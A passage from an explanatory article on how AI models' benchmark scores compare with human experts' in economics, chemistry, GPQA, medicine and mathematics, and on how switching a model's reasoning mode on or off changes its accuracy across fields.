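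Models may have learned that published studies usually report an effect. Predicting an increase or decrease is then a good way to score well, but it makes a model a poor guide to policies that don't work. The task is also partly unfair, because statistical significance depends on sample size and measurement precision as well as on the economics. A short description of the setting may give a model too little information to predict significance, and an economist would have the same difficulty.

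### Three economists on the same task

Lee and colleagues asked three economics professors to answer ten questions of each type. Two of the three were authors of the benchmark. The table compares the professors' accuracy with the average for 12 proprietary models on the same questions.

| Task | Economists (%) | Proprietary models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Economics finding alone | 35.6 | 55.8 |
| Finance finding alone | 70.0 | 91.7 |
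| With a related study | 70.0 | 68.9 |
| Pairs with different results | 47.2 | 36.3 |
| Related result falsified | 23.3 | 50.3 |

Across all the questions with a related study, the economists and the models did about equally well. The economists had a sizeable lead only when the two studies in a pair had different results, where they had to recognise that a finding from one setting might not apply in another. Expertise plausibly helps most on these questions, but the sample is far too small to establish that. Each economist answered only ten questions with a related study, and only some of those pairs had different results. The economists also came from different subfields and did not necessarily get questions from their own.

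The economists' low score on falsified results should not count heavily against them. Economists don't expect colleagues to invent results, and they are usually right to trust a reported finding. Models that ignored the false result may have recognised that it was implausible or remembered the original paper.

### Agreement with a panel of economists

Some economic questions can't be settled by derivation or by a single study. Since 2011, a research centre now called the Kent A. Clark Center has asked leading economists whether they agree with statements about trade, taxes, financial regulation and other policies. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) gave 885 of these statements to 15 models and compared each model's answer with the economists' most common answer to each statement. The choices ranged from "Strongly Agree" to "Strongly Disagree".

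Gemini 3.0 Flash matched the panel's most common answer 64.6% of the time, GPT-5.2 63.6% and GPT-4o 61.4%. These scores are much closer together than the same models' scores on competition mathematics or graduate-level science. Individual economists on the panel gave the most common answer only 52.4% of the time. The models' higher scores don't make them better economists, because a model that always reported the majority opinion would score 100%, even where the majority was wrong.

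Several models exceed 95% if answers within one category of the experts' most common answer also count as correct. That standard is very lenient, because a model that always answered "Agree" would pass whenever the most common answer was "Strongly Agree", "Agree" or "Uncertain".

The models' answers differed more from the panel's on questions that divided the economists. Gürdal and Torul take this as evidence that the models rely on a clear consensus in their training data. They may be right, but a very good economist would get a similar result, because when only 40% of the panel choose the most common answer, the measure counts the other 60% as wrong too.

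The models also agreed with one another much more than the economists did. On the most divisive third of the questions, two models gave the same answer 61% of the time, compared with 31% for two economists. Matching advice from several models on a contested policy is therefore weaker confirmation than matching advice from several independent experts.

The study provides little evidence about inference compute because Gürdal and Torul left optional reasoning modes off. Only two of the 15 models, DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek Reasoner, wrote a long chain of thought by default. They matched the panel 56.1% and 51.6% of the time, and DeepSeek's non-reasoning V3 Chat matched it 54.8% of the time. With 885 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the differences are too small to show whether reasoning helped or hurt.

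## Comparing models with human experts

When OpenAI announced o1, it reported that the model had outscored people with PhDs on GPQA Diamond. The human score in such a comparison can change by 20 points or more depending on who takes the test and how testers combine their answers. In later studies, reasoning models often did as well as physicians and mathematicians, or better. But people and models differ in speed, how much they know and the mistakes they make, so similar scores can hide large differences in ability.

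### What goes into a human score

An expert in one branch of a subject may know little about another. In *ChemExplain* (2026), a test of chemical explanations, eight chemists answered the same 600 questions. They averaged 73.3%, but one scored 94.1% on questions in his own field.

At least five of the eight chemists chose the keyed answer on 94.0% of the questions. The majority did so well because the chemists' errors were scattered. On the 414 questions that two or three of them missed, those chemists picked different wrong answers 78% of the time. The expert score could therefore be 73%, for the average chemist, or 94%, for the panel. GPT-5.4 made 140 errors, apparently on the same 600 questions, so it scored about 77%, slightly better than the average chemist and much worse than the panel.

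*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, their fields and qualifications, and how the testers recruited them. It also recommends calculating the necessary sample size, because small groups give unreliable averages. One person's score on ten questions has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, so the three economists who answered ten questions of each type for *EconCausal* provided only a rough baseline.

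People also have to make an effort. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) measured how accurately people judged research pitches. Excluding junior raters who spent less than a minute on each pitch raised the juniors' average accuracy from 25.3% to 31.7%, although the difference was only marginally significant. Paying for correct answers may also help. In a pilot study for *ChatBench* (2025), it raised accuracy by about three points. The participants were ordinary online workers who gave some of their answers after talking to a chatbot, so the effect on specialists could be quite different.

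Time and tools matter most on long tasks. *TasteVal* (2026) tests judgement in AI research. Its designers hired 24 people with research experience directly related to their tasks and paid each to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two people attempted each task, with equal time and computing budgets. They used the same AI model to write their code but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

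The designers took the best human attempt at each task as the expert score. This standard is demanding, but fair if the model also gets several attempts. If the model gets only one, its attempt is compared with the better of two people's. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses "human expert level" in two senses. On MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, it also means the best expert's score, while on GPQA Diamond it means the average score of a group.

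### Three expert scores for GPQA

People quote three different expert scores for GPQA. o1's 77.3% on the Diamond subset is higher than two of them and lower than the third.

| Expert score | Who answered | Which questions | Did these answers help select the questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | GPQA's expert checkers | Full GPQA | No |
| 70% | PhDs recruited by OpenAI | Diamond | No |
| 81% | GPQA's expert checkers | Diamond | Yes |

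The checkers who scored 65% had PhDs in the relevant fields or were working towards them, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*. Their score covers the full GPQA, including many questions that the designers left out of Diamond, but Artificial Analysis presents it as the expert score on Diamond.

The 70% figure is evidently the score of the people OpenAI recruited to answer the Diamond questions for o1's launch. Inspect Evals attributes a more exact figure, 69.7%, to the GPQA paper. OpenAI's test is the more likely source, because 138 right answers out of 198 is 69.7%, and no number of right answers out of the full 448 rounds to that percentage.

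OpenAI did not say in its announcement how many people took part, how long they had, or whether they answered only questions in their own fields. If there was one human answer per question, o1's lead of 7.6 points has a 95% interval from about −1 to 16 points. OpenAI wrote that the results did not mean o1 was more capable than a PhD in every respect, only that it was "more proficient in solving some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve".

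Stanford HAI uses the highest expert baseline, 81.2%, so it names OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.7%, as the first model to beat the experts. By OpenAI's baseline, o1 had already beaten them.

The 81.2% is probably too high because the designers used these same experts' answers to choose the Diamond questions. Suppose every expert has a 65% chance of answering any question correctly. Two checkers would both be right on about 42% of the questions and score 100% on those, but a new expert would still score only 65% on them. Real questions vary in difficulty, so a new expert would do somewhat better on the selected questions than on the full set, but probably not as well as the checkers.

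OpenAI's recruits had no part in selecting the questions, and they scored 11.5 points lower than the checkers. This gap is consistent with selection having raised the checkers' scores, although the recruits may also have been less expert or less motivated. Selection lowers non-experts' scores, because the designers kept questions that most of them had missed.

In short descriptions of the selection rule, such as the one in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), both checkers had to answer correctly. Applied strictly, this rule would give the checkers a score of 100% on the selected questions. The designers must have allowed exceptions, perhaps for questions where a checker later recognised a mistake.

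Of the three figures, 70% is the best baseline for Diamond. It was measured on the Diamond questions and comes from people whose answers were not used to build the test, though OpenAI published few details about them. The leading models now score about 96%, which is higher than all three figures.

### o1-preview on written medical cases

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's first reasoning models with physicians. The study tested o1-preview on five sets of written cases and the full o1 on real emergency patients. *Science* published the final version on April 30, 2026, under a title that omits "superhuman".

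The largest set contained 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. For each, o1-preview wrote a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the patient's illness. In the preprint, the right diagnosis was on the list in 78.3% of cases and at the top in 52%. On 70 of these cases, o1-preview named the exact diagnosis or a very close one 88.6% of the time, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4 in an earlier study. Two physicians also rated o1-preview's choice of the next diagnostic test, judging it correct in 87.5% of cases and unhelpful in 1.5%.

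The journal had already published the cases, so o1-preview could have learned some of the answers in training. It scored 79.8% on cases from before its training data ended and 73.5% on later ones. The difference is not statistically significant, but the percentages imply only 34 later cases, which is too few to rule out a moderate benefit from memory.

Another experiment tested how well o1-preview explained its reasoning about 20 virtual patients. Each case had four stages, and physicians marked the 80 resulting pieces of writing on a ten-point scale. o1-preview earned full marks on 78 and GPT-4 on 47. In an earlier study, attending physicians, who have completed their training, earned full marks on 28, and residents, who are still training, on 16. o1-preview was not significantly better than GPT-4 or either group of physicians at including the dangerous conditions that a doctor must not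 miss in its first list of possible diagnoses.

The widest gap was in management (deciding what to do for a patient). On five cases, o1-preview's median score was 86% in the preprint and 89% in the final paper. GPT-4 scored 42%, physicians who could use GPT-4 scored 41%, and physicians with conventional resources such as web search scored 34%.

Six further diagnostic cases had never been public, so o1-preview could not have memorised them. It scored 97%, compared with 92% for GPT-4, 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for physicians without it. None of o1-preview's leads was statistically significant. Its estimated lead over physicians without GPT-4 was 20 points, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 41. Six cases were too few to tell whether the model was better than the physicians or about equally good.

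The last written exercise asked for the probability of a disease before and after a medical test result. o1-preview's estimates were about as good as GPT-4's, but better for a heart stress test.

This table shows where the preprint found a clear improvement from GPT-4 to o1-preview.

| Task | GPT-4 | o1-preview | Clear improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis in 70 published cases | 72.9% | 88.6% | Yes |
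| Full marks for written reasoning, out of 80 | 47 | 78 | Yes |
| Management of 5 cases | 42% | 86% | Yes |
| Listing dangerous conditions in 18 cases | Not significantly different | 92% | No |
| Diagnosis in 6 unpublished cases | 92% | 97% | No |
| Estimating probabilities in 5 cases | Similar | Similar | On one case only |

GPT-4 had little room for improvement on the unpublished cases. Reasoning training is only one possible cause of the gains on the other cases and in OpenAI's launch results.

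### The emergency patients

In the emergency department experiment, o1, GPT-4o and two attending physicians assessed the same patients. The researchers chose patients at random from those admitted to a Boston hospital over two weeks, and included 76 in the final analysis. The models and physicians read each patient's record as it stood at three points: triage, when a nurse judges how urgent the case is; the emergency physician's assessment; and admission to a ward or intensive care. At each point, they listed up to five possible diagnoses.

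Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Software had put every list in the same format and spelled out the abbreviations to hide differences in style. The graders also had to guess the source of each list, and both answered "can't tell" about 84% of the time, so the blinding seems to have worked.

At triage, o1 identified the correct or nearly correct diagnosis for 67.1% of the patients, while the two physicians did so for 55.3% and 50.0%, according to the medical reference service epocrates. By admission, the scores had risen to 81.6% for o1 and to 78.9% and 69.7% for the physicians, according to allenlimd's *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*. o1's lead over the better physician fell from nine patients to two as more information became available.

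Even the triage result is imprecise. If the scores are treated as separate samples, o1's lead over the better physician has a 95% interval from about −4 to 27 points. Comparing the results patient by patient might narrow it. Two physicians are also too few to represent the profession, and these two specialized in internal medicine, not emergency medicine.

In the preprint, GPT-4o also outperformed the physicians, though it did worse than o1 overall. Some of o1's advantage over the physicians therefore probably did not come from reasoning training.

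### Objections to the medical study

allenlimd's critique, which is also an online letter to *Science*, argues that the scoring rewarded long lists. One management question offered 19 points spread over 22 items and took nothing off for unnecessary tests. For a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, and graders still rated the plan "helpful".

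This is a strong objection to the most quoted result, in which o1-preview scored 89% on the management cases and physicians scored 34%. A doctor who orders only the most useful tests would score badly on such a scale. Longer answers may also explain part of o1-preview's improvement over GPT-4. The objection is weaker for the emergency patients, because nobody was allowed to list more than five diagnoses.

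allenlimd also notes that in five of the six experiments, the physicians' results came from earlier studies with different graders. A difference in how strictly the graders marked could therefore look like a difference between the model and the doctors. The emergency experiment avoids this problem as well, and it found a much smaller gap.

Brodeur and colleagues acknowledged that they tested the models working alone, without a doctor to use or question the answers, and covered only internal and emergency medicine. They called the emergency experiment a proof of concept, because the main decisions in emergency care are often about urgency, immediate treatment and where to send the patient, and an exact diagnosis can wait. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, said in an interview that the study showed that the models' diagnostic performance holds up on real clinical data, but not that using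 them improves patient care (Narang, 2026, *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*).

Outside researchers raised further concerns in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. Wei Xing pointed out that the study did not analyse which patients the model got wrong, so its errors might be concentrated among older people or those with unusual symptoms. Xing also suggested that physicians with GPT-4 may have deferred to it, since they scored almost the same as GPT-4 alone. Aldo Faisal called the evaluation "exemplary" but noted that the model received only text, with no scans or heart tracings. The physicians in the experiment also worked from the written record, which contains much less information than a physician has at the bedside.

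### A human contest on FrontierMath

Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a contest that gave people conditions closer to a model's. About 40 people competed at MIT in eight teams of four or five. Some were exceptional mathematics undergraduates, and the others were specialists who had a graduate degree or were working towards one. Each team had 4.5 hours to solve 23 problems and could search the web and write code, but could not use generative AI. The top three teams won prizes of $1,000, $800 and $400, and everyone else received $150.

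The teams solved 19% of the 23 problems on average, with most scoring between 13% and 26%. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, at medium effort, solved five problems, or 22%, less than one problem more than the average team. But eight problems, or 35%, were solved by at least one team, including all five that o4-mini solved.

The pooled score favours the humans because it gives them eight attempts at each problem, while o4-mini had one. It is similar to a pass@8 score, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in eight tries. The average team score favours o4-mini because no team had specialists in all four of the contest's advanced fields. Epoch AI concluded that a fair human score for the contest was probably between 20% and 30%, and o4-mini's score falls within that range.

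Estimating a human score for the full FrontierMath is harder, because the contest had a larger share of research-level problems. Epoch AI reweighted the results to match the full test's mix of difficulty, which raised the average team's score to about 30% and the pooled score to 52%. The same method predicted 37% for o4-mini, which actually scored 19% on the full test. The contest's easier problems were probably easier than their counterparts in the full test, so the reweighted human scores are probably too high as well.

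The contest also took place before the 2026 audit of FrontierMath's answers, so both the teams and o4-mini may have solved more problems than they were credited with.

### Why equal accuracy is not equal ability

o4-mini and the average team had similar scores, but they reached them at very different speeds. The model took about 5 to 20 minutes per problem, or at most eight hours for all 23. Each team used about 20 person-hours. People who answered a survey after the contest had spent around 40 minutes on their favourite problem alone. For work in which an answer is easy to check, a model that is no more accurate than a team can still be more useful because it is so much faster.

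The time limit also affects who wins. Epoch AI cites research on machine-learning tasks in which people kept improving after AI systems had levelled off, so a longer contest might have favoured the human teams. But that research dates from 2025 or earlier, and OpenAI's later work on the Navier–Stokes problem suggests AI systems can now make progress for days.

A comparison that leaves out cost can make a model look like a better or worse substitute for an expert than it is. Epoch AI did not report how much o4-mini's answers cost, and OpenAI gave no price for o1's at launch. A model that matches an expert in a single cheap attempt may be a good substitute, but one that needs a thousand attempts may be a poor one. Readers can't distinguish these cases by accuracy score unless the testers also report the budget.

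Models also have an advantage in breadth. Imagine a test covering ten fields equally, on which a specialist scores 95% in one field and 50% in the others. The specialist averages 54.5%, well below a model that scores 80% in every field, but someone who needs an answer in the specialist's field would do better to ask the specialist. The eight chemists show a milder version of this effect, as one of them scored about 21 points higher in his own field than the group did overall. Epoch AI chose contest problems that needed less background knowledge, or that suited the people taking part, to compare reasoning rather than knowledge.

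Models that do well on a wide range of exams can still do worse than people on other tasks. Stanford HAI reports that people read about 90% of the clocks correctly on ClockBench, a test of analogue clocks, while the best model in March 2026 read 50.6%. When people misread a clock, they were typically off by three minutes, while models were off by one to three hours. Models can also fail surprisingly on text questions. In May 2026, Epoch AI wrote that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly missed one of the school-level problems in GSM8K. People also get that question wrong, and Epoch AI's impression is that such failures are becoming harder to find.

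In medicine, the kind of error can matter more than the number of errors. Missing a heart attack and missing a mild infection each count as one wrong diagnosis, but the first may kill the patient. o1-preview's list of possible diagnoses was often better than GPT-4's, yet the study found no significant improvement in listing the conditions doctors must not miss. Judges who read a whole answer can give a serious error more weight. Olympiad judges do this with a gap in a proof, and professionals can do it when they assess finished work.

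## Switching the reasoning on and off in the same model

o1 differed from GPT-4o in its training data and its ability to run code, as well as in its long chain of thought. A model with a thinking mode allows a closer test, because the same weights can answer the same questions with and without long reasoning. In such tests, reasoning helps most with mathematics, physics, accounting and logical argument. It adds much less where the answer depends on a fact the model doesn't have, and on some tasks longer reasoning lowers accuracy.

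### What the switch controls for

The model has the same training whether reasoning is on or off, so a difference in chemistry knowledge can't explain a gap between the two scores. Testers can also compare the two settings question by question, which the averages in o1's launch results did not allow.

Turning the thinking mode off does not undo the reasoning training. That training may have improved the model's quick answers, in which case the gain from turning thinking on understates what the training added. It may instead have made quick answers worse, because developers mostly reward answers that follow long reasoning, and then the gain overstates what the training added. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Yang, Gao and Wu, 2025) reports a possible example of worse quick answers. On MMLU, the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 77.7% when it answered immediately and 85.6% when it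 reasoned first, a gain of 7.9 points. Qwen 32B, a non-reasoning model of the same size from the same company, scored 79.5% with immediate answers. Measured from that score, QwQ's gain is 6.1 points.

A model with its thinking mode off may still write out a few steps of reasoning in its visible answer, unless the prompt forbids it. If turning thinking mode on produces only a small gain, that may mean the short reasoning was enough.

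DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share only a pretrained base, though researchers often treat them as one model with reasoning switched off and on. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested both on programming problems and gave the original V3 a rating of 557 and R1 a rating of 1442. A V3 update from March 2025, still a non-reasoning model, reached 984. The apparent gain from reasoning is therefore 885 points over the original V3 but 458 over the update. The update also wrote 2.7 times as many tokens per problem as the original, so the distinction between reasoning and non-reasoning models was already becoming less clear.

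### Thirteen fields

Yang and colleagues made the broadest comparison by subject. They grouped MMLU's 57 subjects into 13 fields and tested 15 models, most of them small non-reasoning models with up to 70 billion parameters. They used two prompts instead of a thinking switch, asking the model either to answer immediately or to give a first answer and then revise it by reasoning step by step.

This table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for nine of the fields.

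| Field | Average of 15 models | Qwen 32B (non-reasoning) | QwQ-32B (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +19.0 | +13.9 | +22.7 |
| Physics | +11.5 | +8.8 | +16.9 |
| Chemistry | +8.6 | +6.6 | +12.6 |
| Computer science | +4.4 | +6.4 | +11.5 |
| Economics and business | +2.3 | +2.7 | +6.1 |
| Biology and medicine | +0.5 | −1.1 | +4.6 |
| Law | −0.9 | −2.3 | +10.5 |
| History | −1.4 | −2.0 | +4.1 |
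| Political science | −3.0 | +0.5 | −1.5 |

Accuracy rose more in physics than in chemistry, and more in chemistry than in biology, the same order as o1's gains at launch. Ten of the 15 models lost accuracy in political science and 11 in history.

We can infer little about reasoning models from those losses. QwQ-32B gained four points in history and more than ten in law, while Qwen 32B lost about two in each. Prompting a model to reason seems less reliable than training it to reason, at least outside the sciences. One pair of models is thin evidence, though, and some of QwQ's gain may come from its weaker immediate answers.

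Yang and colleagues also separated the answers that reasoning corrected from those it spoiled. Suppose a model is right on a share a of questions when it answers immediately. If reasoning corrects a share c of its wrong answers and spoils a share s of its right ones, the change in accuracy is

(1 − a)c − as

Phi 14B, a Microsoft model, answered 78.1% of the questions correctly at first. Reasoning corrected 46.7% of its wrong answers, which added 10.2 points, and made 5.4% of its right answers wrong, which subtracted 4.2, for a net gain of 6.0 points. In LLaMA 1B, the smallest model, reasoning made about half of the right answers wrong, and the net gain was almost zero.

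The formula also shows why gains shrink on easy exams. At Phi's rates, reasoning would stop helping once about 90% of the immediate answers were right, because there would be few errors to correct and many right answers to change to wrong ones. This could explain some of the losses in political science, if the models already answered most of those questions correctly.

### Professional exams

Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO*, tested models on KMMLU-Pro, a set of 2,822 multiple-choice questions from the exams for 14 licensed professions in Korea. They prompted every model to work step by step, so the comparison is mostly between short and long reasoning.

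This table shows accuracy in percent without and with reasoning. The first two models have a thinking mode, and the last column compares V3 with R1.

| Exam | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek V3 and R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public accountant | 68.3 → 78.8 | 55.8 → 69.2 | 50.0 → 66.8 |
| Tax accountant | 64.3 → 70.2 | 49.6 → 61.8 | 42.4 → 60.5 |
| Customs broker | 67.9 → 75.5 | 52.8 → 61.6 | 47.8 → 69.2 |
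| Patent attorney | 63.3 → 74.3 | 45.9 → 57.8 | 48.6 → 57.8 |
| Lawyer | 53.3 → 56.0 | 39.3 → 42.7 | 36.0 → 38.0 |
| Judicial scrivener | 55.6 → 50.0 | 38.4 → 43.4 | 38.9 → 45.5 |
| Physician | 93.3 → 92.7 | 84.7 → 88.0 | 84.7 → 92.7 |
| All 14 exams | 74.5 → 77.7 | 62.1 → 68.2 | 60.8 → 71.3 |

Scores rose most on the accounting and tax exams, which involve a lot of calculation, though Qwen3-32B, a smaller model in the same family, lost about two points on the public accountant exam. Bar exam scores rose only two or three points. Results were mixed on the exam for judicial scriveners, who prepare legal documents. Claude did worse on that exam with reasoning, but the number of exams it passed overall rose from 10 to 12.

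Many of the individual gains are uncertain because each exam has only 109 to 288 questions. Hong and colleagues mark five of Claude's gains as statistically significant, but only the gain in public accounting is significant in a standard two-sided test that treats each pair of scores as two separate samples with one answer per question.

The paper also reports gains as relative percentages, so R1's 16.8-point lead over V3 in public accounting appears as 33.66%. For six Qwen models, the listed gain for herbal pharmacists is the same as for doctors of Korean medicine. This doesn't match the raw scores and is probably a copying error.

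Hong and colleagues then varied the number of tokens that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B could use for reasoning. Overall accuracy rose as the models were allowed more tokens, but scores on the judicial scrivener and herbal pharmacist exams barely improved. Claude already scored 92% on the herbal pharmacist exam, so it had little left to gain. Its judicial scrivener score was low enough to improve substantially, but its errors on that exam more likely came from not knowing Korean law.

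The Law School Admission Test (LSAT) measures logical reasoning and reading comprehension, and requires no knowledge of the law. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on 1,037 past questions with their thinking modes turned off.

| Model | Section | Thinking off (%) | Thinking on (%) | Right only with thinking | Right only without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
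| GPT-5 | Logical reasoning | 95.3 | 99.1 | 26 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | Reading | 95.8 | 98.5 | 12 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Logical reasoning | 94.0 | 97.9 | 28 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Reading | 97.5 | 97.8 | 5 | 4 |

Across both sections, thinking raised GPT-5's accuracy by 3.4 points, removing about three quarters of its errors, and Claude's by 2.5 points, removing more than half. Claude gained only in logical reasoning. Ku concludes that thinking helps inference more than text comprehension, but GPT-5 improved clearly in both, and Claude had only about ten reading errors to correct.

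The models may have seen these past questions in training. On a 77-question exam from April 2025, after both models' training data ended, GPT-5 answered four fewer questions correctly with thinking off than with it on, and Claude answered six fewer. Neither model answered any question correctly only with thinking off.

### Programming problems

Zheng and colleagues collected 584 programming contest problems for LiveCodeBench Pro, and olympiad medallists labelled each by the skills it needs. R1's advantage over V3 was almost 1,400 rating points in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting, and about 700 on problems involving segment trees, a standard way of organising data. In game theory, R1's advantage was among its smallest, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse with reasoning than without.

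In a typical counting problem, the solver counts the ways to split a list of numbers into groups without exceeding a limit on how much the numbers in each group differ. The solver builds up the count one number at a time, and each step follows from the last. In one of the game theory problems, two players take turns repainting cells in a row. The solver has to notice that the position values eventually repeat every 34 cells, and the program is then short to write. Zheng and colleagues suggest that current reasoning methods may be inherently limited on problems that depend on a single insight like this, but the mathematical proofs of 2026 make a permanent limit seem unlikely.

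The 1,400-point figure is also less precise than it looks. V3 solved about an eighth of the easy problems and none of the medium or hard ones. Combinatorics problems were harder than average, so V3 may have solved almost none of them, and a rating is very uncertain when a model almost always fails. The game theory result is based on only 27 of the 584 problems.

Claude's overall results are easier to interpret. Reasoning helped it with problems near the edge of its ability but not with those well beyond it. Its success rate rose from 16.9% to 36.6% on easy problems but stayed at 1.4% on medium problems and zero on hard ones. The cost per problem rose from about 5 cents to 29 cents.

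Giving a model more attempts had a different effect. With ten attempts per problem, the rating of OpenAI's o4-mini at medium effort rose from 1793 to about 2334. Game theory was among the five categories that improved the most. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a solver can often guess the key idea in these problems, so ten separate guesses help. The researchers used different models for the two experiments, so the effects of more attempts and longer reasoning can't be compared directly.

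### Small gains

The gains can be small even in a mathematical profession. In *ActuBench*, Schmidt (2026) tested six pairs of settings on 100 difficult multiple-choice questions for actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers and pension funds. Reasoning raised accuracy by about 3.5 points on average, at about 2.5 times the cost. Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, rose from 85% to 98% at 4.7 times the cost. The other five pairs gained about 1.6 points on average, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose accuracy fell by two points.

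With 100 questions, a difference of one or two points means one or two answers, which could easily be chance. Opus's 13-point difference is much harder to explain by chance.

The average may also understate the benefit of reasoning because some models probably still reasoned in their "standard" setting. Ku lists Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models compared, as having no off switch, and other researchers class Grok 3 mini, another of them, as a reasoning model. Schmidt's prompt could instead make the benefit look larger, because it told models to reply with a single letter. Opus therefore couldn't write out even brief working when its thinking mode was off, and a few written steps might have recovered part of the 13 points.

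Reasoning helped even less with labelling specialist documents. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models the guidelines that human experts had used to label texts in finance, law and biomedicine. They compared two reasoning models, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the best of four non-reasoning models on each of five datasets, with and without step-by-step prompts. The reasoning model did significantly better in two of the 20 comparisons.

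This comparison is between different models rather than the same model with reasoning on and off, and it favours the non-reasoning models by taking the best of four on each dataset. With 200 texts per dataset, the study could also have missed gains of several points. But Tseng and colleagues also ran a within-model test, asking each non-reasoning model to work step by step. Average accuracy fell for all four, by between 0.4 and 1.7 points. A likely reason is that the difficulty lies in applying a category the way the experts did, and no calculation would settle a borderline case.

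### Varying the length of reasoning

Testers can also compare different amounts of reasoning, which is the only option for models that always reason. For models with public weights, *s1* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) introduced budget forcing, which controls the amount of reasoning more directly than an effort setting does. When the model is about to end its reasoning, software adds the word "Wait" and the model continues. The software can also end the reasoning early and make the model answer.

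In the Humanity's Last Exam data, the longest chains may simply have come from the hardest questions. Controlling the length of the reasoning avoids this problem. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) used two designs to look for harm from longer reasoning. One asked models for different amounts of reasoning. The other had each model answer every question five times and ranked the answers by the length of their reasoning. The second design keeps the question the same, but a chain may still be long because the model took a wrong turn early on.

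One task added distractions to simple counting questions. For example, a prompt said that you have an apple and an orange, added irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and asked how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning. Its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as the reasoning grew longer, and to about 80% when the distraction was code. This happened when the researchers controlled the amount of reasoning, so the extra length probably caused at least some of the errors.

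The result for DeepSeek R1 is less clear. With five distractions, its accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest, but it did not fall this way when the researchers set the reasoning budget. OpenAI's o3 was more stable, and it improved with a larger budget when the distraction was code.

In another experiment, the models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it put less weight on study and more on sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted grades less well. A few examples of real students with their grades largely fixed the problem.

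Familiar wording could also mislead the models. Gema and colleagues wrote questions that resembled famous puzzles but had trivial answers. One described the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Models often tried to solve the famous puzzle instead of answering "one".

Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose failures, so the results don't measure how common such failures are in ordinary use. On standard arithmetic tests, including one with irrelevant information, accuracy did not fall with longer reasoning. On logic puzzles, longer answers were less accurate when the models chose their own length, but several models improved when the researchers asked for more reasoning. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and later training may have reduced the problem.

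### Recalling facts

Turning on a model's thinking mode helps even with questions that leave nothing to work out, such as where a band played its first concert. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), thinking raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20.1 points and of popular facts by 11.3. GPT-5 gained 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse questions, which start from what would normally be the answer.

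The gain came mostly from facts the models had stored but could not produce immediately. In models trained for reasoning, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of these facts, but at most 20% of the facts the models had not stored.

*Thinking to Recall* (2026) offers two explanations. A model may first write down related facts, which make the right answer easier to retrieve. The extra tokens also give it more computation, whatever they contain. The second explanation seems to conflict with the early experiment in which a row of dots did not improve accuracy, but that experiment used arithmetic problems and a model with no reasoning training, so both results could be right.

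The benefit soon levels off. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions without web access. They told most models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". o4-mini's accuracy hardly changed when it used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens. On one set, GPT-5 improved by a few points between low and medium effort, but not between medium and high. The two Gemini 2.5 models gained over six points on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, when their reasoning budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, mainly because the smallest budgets cut their reasoning short.

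More reasoning often produced more wrong answers, even where accuracy stayed the same. On SimpleQA, the share of questions that GPT-5 mini got wrong rose by more than 15 points as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. For gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights, the share rose by 25 points. About 95% of that model's new errors were on questions it had previously declined to answer.

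Zhao and colleagues read some of gpt-oss-20b's reasoning to see how this happened. In one case, the model suggested that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005". It then invented supporting details, became "fairly sure" and gave the wrong year. A score that counts only right answers would miss this harm, because it gives zero to both "I don't know" and a confident error.

A few models instead declined to answer more often when they used more reasoning. Grok 3 mini made fewer errors on SimpleQA, but in 93% of the cases where an error disappeared, it had declined to answer. This helps people who rely on its answers, but it isn't better recall.

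### Why the gains differ

Zhao and colleagues distinguish questions limited by computation, where the model has what it needs but hasn't yet worked out the answer, from questions limited by information, where it lacks a fact. Reasoning can't supply a fact that was in neither the question nor the training data.

They state the second point mathematically. Let A be the right answer, M the trained model and R the model's final response. The mutual information I(A; R) measures how much the response reveals about the right answer. For a given question, if the model has no outside source,

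I(A; R) ≤ I(A; M)

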